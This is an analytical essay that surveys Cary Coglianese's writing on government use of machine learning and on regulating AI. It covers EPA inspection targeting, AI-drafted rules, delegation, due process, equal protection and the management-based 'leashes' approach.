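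The article is mainly about models that agencies use to write rules, and disclosing those models doesn't help anyone evade an inspection. For inspections, an agency could publish the model's objective, the kinds of data it uses and its test results, but keep this year's scores confidential. The agency may not need a model that is very hard to interpret. Benami and her colleagues used hundreds of millions of EPA records and found that fairly simple models provided much of the predictive power.

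### What agencies have in 2026

Reported federal use of AI is growing very fast. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Memorandum M-25-21, which urges agencies to use more AI and requires them to publish an inventory of their uses at least once a year. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up 105 percent from 1,757 a year earlier, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* puts the increase at 69 percent.

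The total is a poor measure of AI use in regulation, though, because a chatbot that summarizes emails can count as much as the hazardous waste model. Only 1,818 of the uses had reached a pilot or full deployment, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). NASA, which does little regulating, reported 425 uses, about 24 times its previous number, according to FedScoop. The count is also incomplete. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report ordinary commercial software in bulk, and Brookings points out that agencies compile the lists themselves and are sometimes unsure what to include.

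EPA is a better example of the capacity Coglianese asked for. Since 2016, states have had to send it many water discharge reports electronically, and Benami and her colleagues could draw on more than 270 million records. EPA has also set up a National Targeting Center that offers predictive models to regional and state regulators. The Chicago researchers have built a model for the Clean Air Act at EPA's request, and they think it could almost double the rate at which inspections detect violations. J-PAL's *The Robot Made Me Do It* describes a proposed trial that would give inspectors access to the model's scores in stages and study whether they change their plans because of them.

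It is harder to say how far agencies have replaced their old computers, because the estimate Coglianese cited of spending on old systems predates 2020 and may no longer hold.

Staffing looks worse. Coglianese had hoped that agencies would replace retiring staff with analysts, but by October 2026 some agencies were struggling to supervise the AI they had, according to an Agriculture Department technology official cited in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026).

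Even EPA's hazardous waste program, with the best-tested model of all, is short of visits. Borst (2026), in *Watchdog*, reported an inspector general's finding that inspections of large waste producers were 20 percent below quota from 2020 to 2024. If the model's 79 percent gain held for every visit, EPA would still come out ahead on violations found:

0.8 × 1.79 = 1.43

That is 43 percent more than inspectors would have found by meeting the full quota with the old method. But because of the shortfall, a fifth of the sites went five years without an inspection, and EPA can't use better targeting to learn what is happening at sites nobody visits.

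### AI in rulemaking

Some agencies have also started using AI to help write rules. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry 2026), a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, collects examples. The Department of Transportation plans to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and added, "We don't even need a very good rule on XYZ." The administration has worked on SweetREX, a tool that looks for parts of regulations that no statute requires, so that agencies can change them faster.

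Supporters think AI could estimate a rule's effects using more variables than a human team could handle, sort public comments, and later check whether the rule worked. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, has recommended that they use algorithms to find redundant rules and incorrect cross-references.

Public Citizen opposes AI at every stage of rulemaking. Skerry argues that models invent facts and citations, and that checking everything they produce could take longer than having experts do the work. She also thinks models cannot make the value judgments that rules require, such as how much clean air is worth. She doubts that agencies need help finding things to regulate, because what usually stops a rule is corporate and political opposition.

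The argument from errors depends on how good the models are, and they are improving quickly. Skerry's comparison with predictive text on a phone already understates what they can do. Her point about value judgments will hold up longer, but it applies much more to choosing a pollution limit than to finding a wrong cross-reference. Zerzan's remark is alarming because a bad safety standard might go unnoticed until someone gets hurt, whereas an official can check a cross-reference in a minute.

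Agencies may need some of this software just to cope with other people's AI. Southern California's air pollution authority rejected a plan to phase out gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it. If agencies do use AI, Public Citizen wants them to disclose when and how they use it, test it beforehand, publish comparisons with human work, and have a person verify the results. Verification will be the hardest to sustain because it takes experts' time, and agencies that adopt AI to cope with staff cuts will have few experts to spare.

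## How did these ideas develop in Coglianese's later work on AI?

Coglianese was writing about automated regulators years before any agency used a chatbot to draft a rule. In May 2016, three months after the Kauffman chapter appeared, the San Francisco Chronicle published his short essay *Robot Regulators Could Eliminate Human Error*. Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, then made the legal case at length and cited the chapter in three footnotes. The 2018 essay came after both. It is an early statement in a programme that had already begun, and Coglianese would probably have written much of his later work without it.

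Since then he has worked on how agencies can use AI themselves and on how they should regulate the AI that companies build.

### Robot regulators

In the newspaper essay, Coglianese imagined computers that process disability claims, license pilots according to their predicted safety risk, and set fines. EPA was already exploring machine learning to help decide which of tens of thousands of chemicals to test in depth. By some estimates, this could save up to $980,000 per toxic chemical identified. Coglianese thought automation would be welcome where it made decisions more accurate and less prejudiced. But he wanted agencies to hire people who understood the technology, and to decide publicly which values the algorithms should promote.

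Coglianese and Lehr gave two reasons for agencies to adopt machine learning. The first, which came from the 2016 chapter, was that companies were using it and regulators had to keep up with the risks. The second was that machine learning would also help with old problems. This reason has nothing to do with the optimizing economy, and it widened the argument to cover almost anything an agency does.

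They described "rulemaking by robot", in which an algorithm helps set a general rule, and "adjudicating by algorithm", in which an algorithm decides one person's or company's case. They concluded that responsible agencies could do both under existing American law.

### Delegation

The Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws. Congress may delegate some of that power to an agency if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and courts have accepted principles as vague as the "public interest". An algorithm needs a goal in mathematical form, so Coglianese and Lehr reasoned that Congress would give clearer instructions than usual when authorizing one.

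Courts dislike it when the government hands public power to private companies, but Coglianese and Lehr thought this was mainly because companies have interests of their own, which algorithms lack. They compared an algorithm to a thermometer that officials use when deciding how cold to store fish. They also cited a case about Arbitron, a private company whose audience measurements the Federal Communications Commission used in limiting how many radio stations one firm could own. The court allowed the commission to use the measurements because it still decided what served the public interest.

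The thermometer comparison is less apt now than it was in 2017. At that time, people had to write the possible rules before an algorithm could choose among them, and Coglianese and Lehr relied on this to show that officials would stay in control. A language model can write the rules too, and Skerry reports that the Department of Transportation plans to use one for this. An official still has to sign the result, but one who signs a draft without studying it has delegated much more than a measurement.

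Coglianese and Lehr also expected judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, though they warned that this might change. In 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright*. Coglianese and a co-author argued in *Loper Bright's Disingenuity* (2025) that the Court had still kept the doctrine's core. If they are wrong, an agency that wants to automate decisions would be safer with explicit permission from Congress.

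### Due process

Before an agency takes away someone's benefits or property, it must follow a fair procedure. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), judges have decided what is fair by weighing three things:

- what the person stands to lose;
- how likely the procedure is to make a mistake, and how much another safeguard would help;
- what that safeguard would cost the government.

An algorithm can make decisions cheaper, so most of the argument is about mistakes. In *Mathews*, the Supreme Court accepted a process in which appeals reversed 3.3 percent of decisions. Judges have objected to error rates of 50 percent and above. Between those figures the cases are inconsistent. One court called 18.96 percent "slight", while another treated 11.67 percent as high.

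Coglianese and Lehr pointed out that reversals undercount mistakes, because some people who wrongly lose their benefits never appeal. If an agency cuts off 1,000 people, 100 of them by mistake, and 33 of those appeal and win, its reversal rate is 3.3 percent but its error rate is 10 percent. An algorithm that wrongly cut off only 60 people would be an improvement, yet its 6 percent error rate could look worse in court than the old 3.3 percent reversal rate. Coglianese and Lehr suggested a trial period in which the agency waits before acting on the algorithm's decisions. People could ask for a hearing in the meantime, and the agency would learn how the two rates compare.

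Coglianese and Lehr conceded more about the right to challenge evidence. They acknowledged that it would rarely be clear why a model had made a particular prediction, and that few claimants, lawyers or hearing officers could investigate. They proposed that independent statisticians review a model before the agency adopts it. This should catch a badly built model, but it won't help someone whose file lists a pension as wages, because the reviewers would never see that file. That person would need an individual hearing, which Coglianese and Lehr also left room for.

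### Discrimination

A federal agency violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection only if it intends to discriminate, not merely because its decisions have unequal results. But judges are much stricter with any decision that classifies people by race, so it matters whether an agency may give a model data on race.

There can be a good reason to give a model data on race. If one group is much larger than another, a model that cannot distinguish them will mostly learn the larger group's pattern and make more mistakes about the smaller one. With data on race, the model can learn a pattern for each group.

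The legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst had objected that including race in a model necessarily makes it a racial classification, because a model's purpose is to classify. Coglianese and Lehr replied that what matters is whether race consistently helps or hurts the members of a group. In one case, the University of Michigan had given 20 extra points to every applicant from an underrepresented minority. But in a machine learning model, race might raise one person's score and lower another's, depending on their other data.

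This is a fair description of the earlier cases, but I don't find it convincing as a principle. If a model rejects a woman but would have approved someone of another race with the same record, she has lost out because of her race, even if the same variable helped her neighbour. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious admissions at Harvard also makes judges less likely to accept the reply. An agency could reduce its legal risk by leaving race out of the model and using it only to test the results.

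### Transparency

In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, Coglianese and Lehr (2018) addressed the complaint that algorithms are "black boxes" whose workings nobody can see. They distinguished "fishbowl transparency", which means letting the public see what government is doing, from "reasoned transparency", which means giving reasons for what it does. They argued that the law doesn't require total openness of either kind, and that an agency can give adequate reasons by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning.

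That seems enough when an agency is choosing which factory to inspect. It is less satisfactory for a man who has lost his disability benefit. He would learn why the agency uses the model, but he would also want to know why he lost the benefit. Coglianese and Lehr expected technical advances to make models easier to explain, which would help him if the explanations were accurate.

### Advice to agencies

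The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) next asked Coglianese to compare human decision making with AI because it wanted to know where agencies should explore using AI. He called his report *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*. In a talk about the report, Coglianese (2021) accepted that the technology has downsides but stressed that it could also have upsides.

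In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai advised officials to ask whether a planned use meets the technical preconditions for AI and whether the tool is likely to do better than the existing process. They also advised them to prepare for public or legal controversy. The comparison with the existing process matters because human officials also make errors and have biases. In *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, Coglianese (2021) even suggested that algorithms might serve democratic institutions more faithfully than people do. But an algorithm optimizes only for the goal someone gave it, which may differ from what the legislature meant.

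ACUS had also commissioned *Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020), a study of how federal agencies were using AI. A summary of the report posted under ACUS's name warns that badly managed AI can "hollow out the human expertise inside agencies". If an agency adopts a model and then lets its experienced claims examiners go, it may have nobody left who can tell when the model starts to fail. Comparing accuracy on the day of adoption would not reveal this danger.

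In a later brief, *AI's Promise and Peril for the U.S. Government* (2020), Engstrom and colleagues added that agencies' own technologists had built many of the most compelling tools. This supports Coglianese's emphasis on hiring.

### Antitrust

In the 2018 essay, Coglianese compared regulators with the police, who had to buy cars once people stopped travelling by horse and buggy. Coglianese and Lai quoted the passage in *Antitrust by Algorithm*, which applies the essay's argument to antitrust. They noted that the best-regarded antitrust agencies also tend to be the largest, but doubted that hiring more experts would still be enough. Online sellers can use software to change prices many times a day. Two booksellers' pricing algorithms once pushed a used textbook to nearly $24 million, and no staff could watch for every such case by hand.

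Agencies would need data almost as fast as the market produces it. Coglianese and Lai suggested making data access part of settlements with firms, or persuading firms to share data voluntarily, but thought legislatures or agencies would probably have to mandate access. A mandate would give agencies the legal power that the 2018 recommendations left out. They also warned that firms may change what they record once they know the government is analyzing it.

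They expected little legal trouble when an agency uses an algorithm for background research or to choose firms for people to investigate. The Securities and Exchange Commission already does the latter. Bell (2021) describes how its algorithms pick out events that may call for an investigation, and an official then decides whether to go further and request trading records.

### Defining the objective

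Coglianese cited the 2018 essay in his 2020 chapter on environmental agencies, where he described four obstacles to using machine learning. They only partly match the recommendations in the essay's abstract:

| 2018 recommendation | 2020 obstacle |
|---|---|
| A more analytically skilled workforce | Too few staff who can use machine learning responsibly |
| Better computing and more complete data | Obsolete computers and data sets that agencies must link |
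| Lessons from earlier periods of innovation | No counterpart |
| No counterpart | Concerns about privacy, fairness and transparency |
| No counterpart | The need for clearly defined objectives |

The last row is the most important addition. Coglianese had already called for public guidance on values in the newspaper essay, but in 2020 it was added to the list of things an agency must have.

"Be accurate" isn't a sufficient objective. Suppose an agency can run a model of dangerous plants at two settings. The cautious setting misses 10 dangerous plants and wrongly flags 200 safe ones. The lenient setting misses 40 and wrongly flags 50, so it makes 90 mistakes instead of 210. But if missing a dangerous plant is ten times as bad as flagging a safe one, the cautious setting does less harm:

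Cautious: (10 × 10) + 200 = 300

Lenient: (40 × 10) + 50 = 450

No amount of data can establish that ten is the right number. Coglianese wanted environmental officials to work out such choices with elected officials, the public, environmental groups and industry, and to decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness. An agency with better computers and cleverer staff still has to make these choices, and if it used to leave the trade-off vague, it now has to write down a number.

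### Regulating companies' AI

*Regulating New Tech* (2021) draws on the 2018 essay more clearly than Coglianese's other writings on private technology do. He cited the essay four times and used the phrase "optimizing economy", but only as one of six labels readers could choose from. He was now more interested in how the new technologies differed than in what they had in common. For example, an algorithm that recognizes speech on a phone raises different problems from one inside a hospital's life-support machine.

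Coglianese explained a regulator's choices with the example of car accidents. The law can make drivers pay when they injure someone, which requires only that the harm can be recognized afterwards. It can also target the causes of accidents with speed limits, stop signs and equipment standards. Regulators can target causes well for cars and buildings because people have long studied them. They know much less about how new technology causes harm, and the causes keep changing.

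Making companies pay for harm avoids that difficulty, but it may not make them careful enough. Insurance may cover the bill, a company may go bankrupt before paying, and managers may not take a distant risk seriously. So Coglianese turned to management-based regulation, which requires firms to plan for, monitor and reduce their own risks. He had been writing about it since 2003, long before "Optimizing Regulation for an Optimizing Economy."

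In the article, Coglianese still held that agencies needed better computers and data, but he now said that people mattered most. He wanted staff who had technical skill and could also deal fairly with companies and the public, because he saw successful regulation as "ultimately more relational than technological".

In a 2023 article on the heterogeneity of machine learning, Coglianese concluded that no single agency could regulate all of it, so several agencies would have to, each in its own specialty. He repeated the advice to build up data science and suggested that regulators use machine learning to protect people from machine learning.

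### Leashes

Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), developed the management-based approach most fully. They do not cite the 2018 essay, so the connection is one of ideas. A guardrail, in their metaphor, is a fixed rule that tells a company how to build its AI, what results to achieve or which uses to avoid. A leash lets the technology go to new places as long as somebody is holding the other end. In practice it would work roughly like this:

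1. The company documents what its AI is for and how people are using it.
2. It looks for ways the AI could fail or cause harm, for example by having testers try to make it misbehave.
3. It writes and follows its own procedures for reducing those risks.
4. It watches for problems after release and revises the plan.
5. A regulator or outside auditor examines the plan and the records behind it.

Coglianese and Crum prefer this to fixed rules because AI is too varied and changes too fast, and companies know more about their own systems than regulators do. They give the example of a ban on using race as a variable. A model can still learn to discriminate through postal codes, and the ban might stop its developers from finding and correcting the problem.

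They don't reject every fixed rule. A car's AI braking system could still have to pass the same test as other brakes, and a law might require chatbots to direct users who ask about self-harm to a crisis line. They would also put a stronger leash on more dangerous systems, with more frequent monitoring or even a requirement that the regulator approve the company's plan.

This partly resolves the optimization mismatch. Every company has the same general duty to manage its risks, but each has a different plan. The regulator gets much of the benefit of tailored law without needing to know enough to write a separate rule for each company. The drawback is that each company now writes many of the rules it must follow, and it may prefer easy ones.

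The evidence that management-based rules work comes from other industries. Toxic pollution fell more in American states that required factories to plan for preventing it than in other states, at least for the first six years. Food safety planning rules reduced foodborne illness. These results are encouraging, but emissions and illnesses are much easier to measure than the number of job applicants a model wrongly rejected, so an AI company's plan could fail without anyone noticing.

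Coglianese and Crum acknowledge that firms may just "go through the motions", and Coglianese had warned in 2021 that this becomes more likely with time. Two companies could file identical plans even if only one had ever delayed a product because of what its testers found. An auditor with a checklist would pass both, but one who understood the technology could ask to see the failed tests and what the engineers changed afterwards. So although management-based regulation spares agencies from writing detailed technical rules, they still need the skilled people Coglianese asked for in 2018.

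The people inside the company have to pay attention too. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona. Its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to identify her as a pedestrian. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's plan might have led to more testing at night. But the car already had a human driver whose job was to take over, and she didn't prevent the crash. She was allegedly watching television on her phone.

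### Recent laws and advice

Coglianese and Crum see their management-based approach in the European Union's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI but requires continuous risk management for high-risk systems. No one can judge the results yet, because an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). Coglianese and Crum also found management-based elements in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has rescinded.

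Coglianese and the Penn statistician Richard Berk also sat on a 20-person committee that contributed to a 389-page report for Pennsylvania's legislators, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn professors advise state-wide guidance on AI regulation* (2026). The report recommends a chief AI officer to coordinate the state's strategy, limits on the use of personal data, and a review of any AI statute three to five years after it takes effect. The review fits Coglianese's view that AI changes too quickly for fixed rules, but the recommendations came from a committee, and he may not have proposed any of them. He praised the report's emphasis on "care and vigilance".

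In a guest post for the newsletter PCB Central, Coglianese again wrote that the variety of AI tools, uses and harms is the fundamental challenge in regulating AI. He has also begun to apply management-based regulation to the government's own AI. In a 2025 chapter, he and N. Shaikh discussed emerging standards for auditing public agencies' AI systems and assessing their impact.
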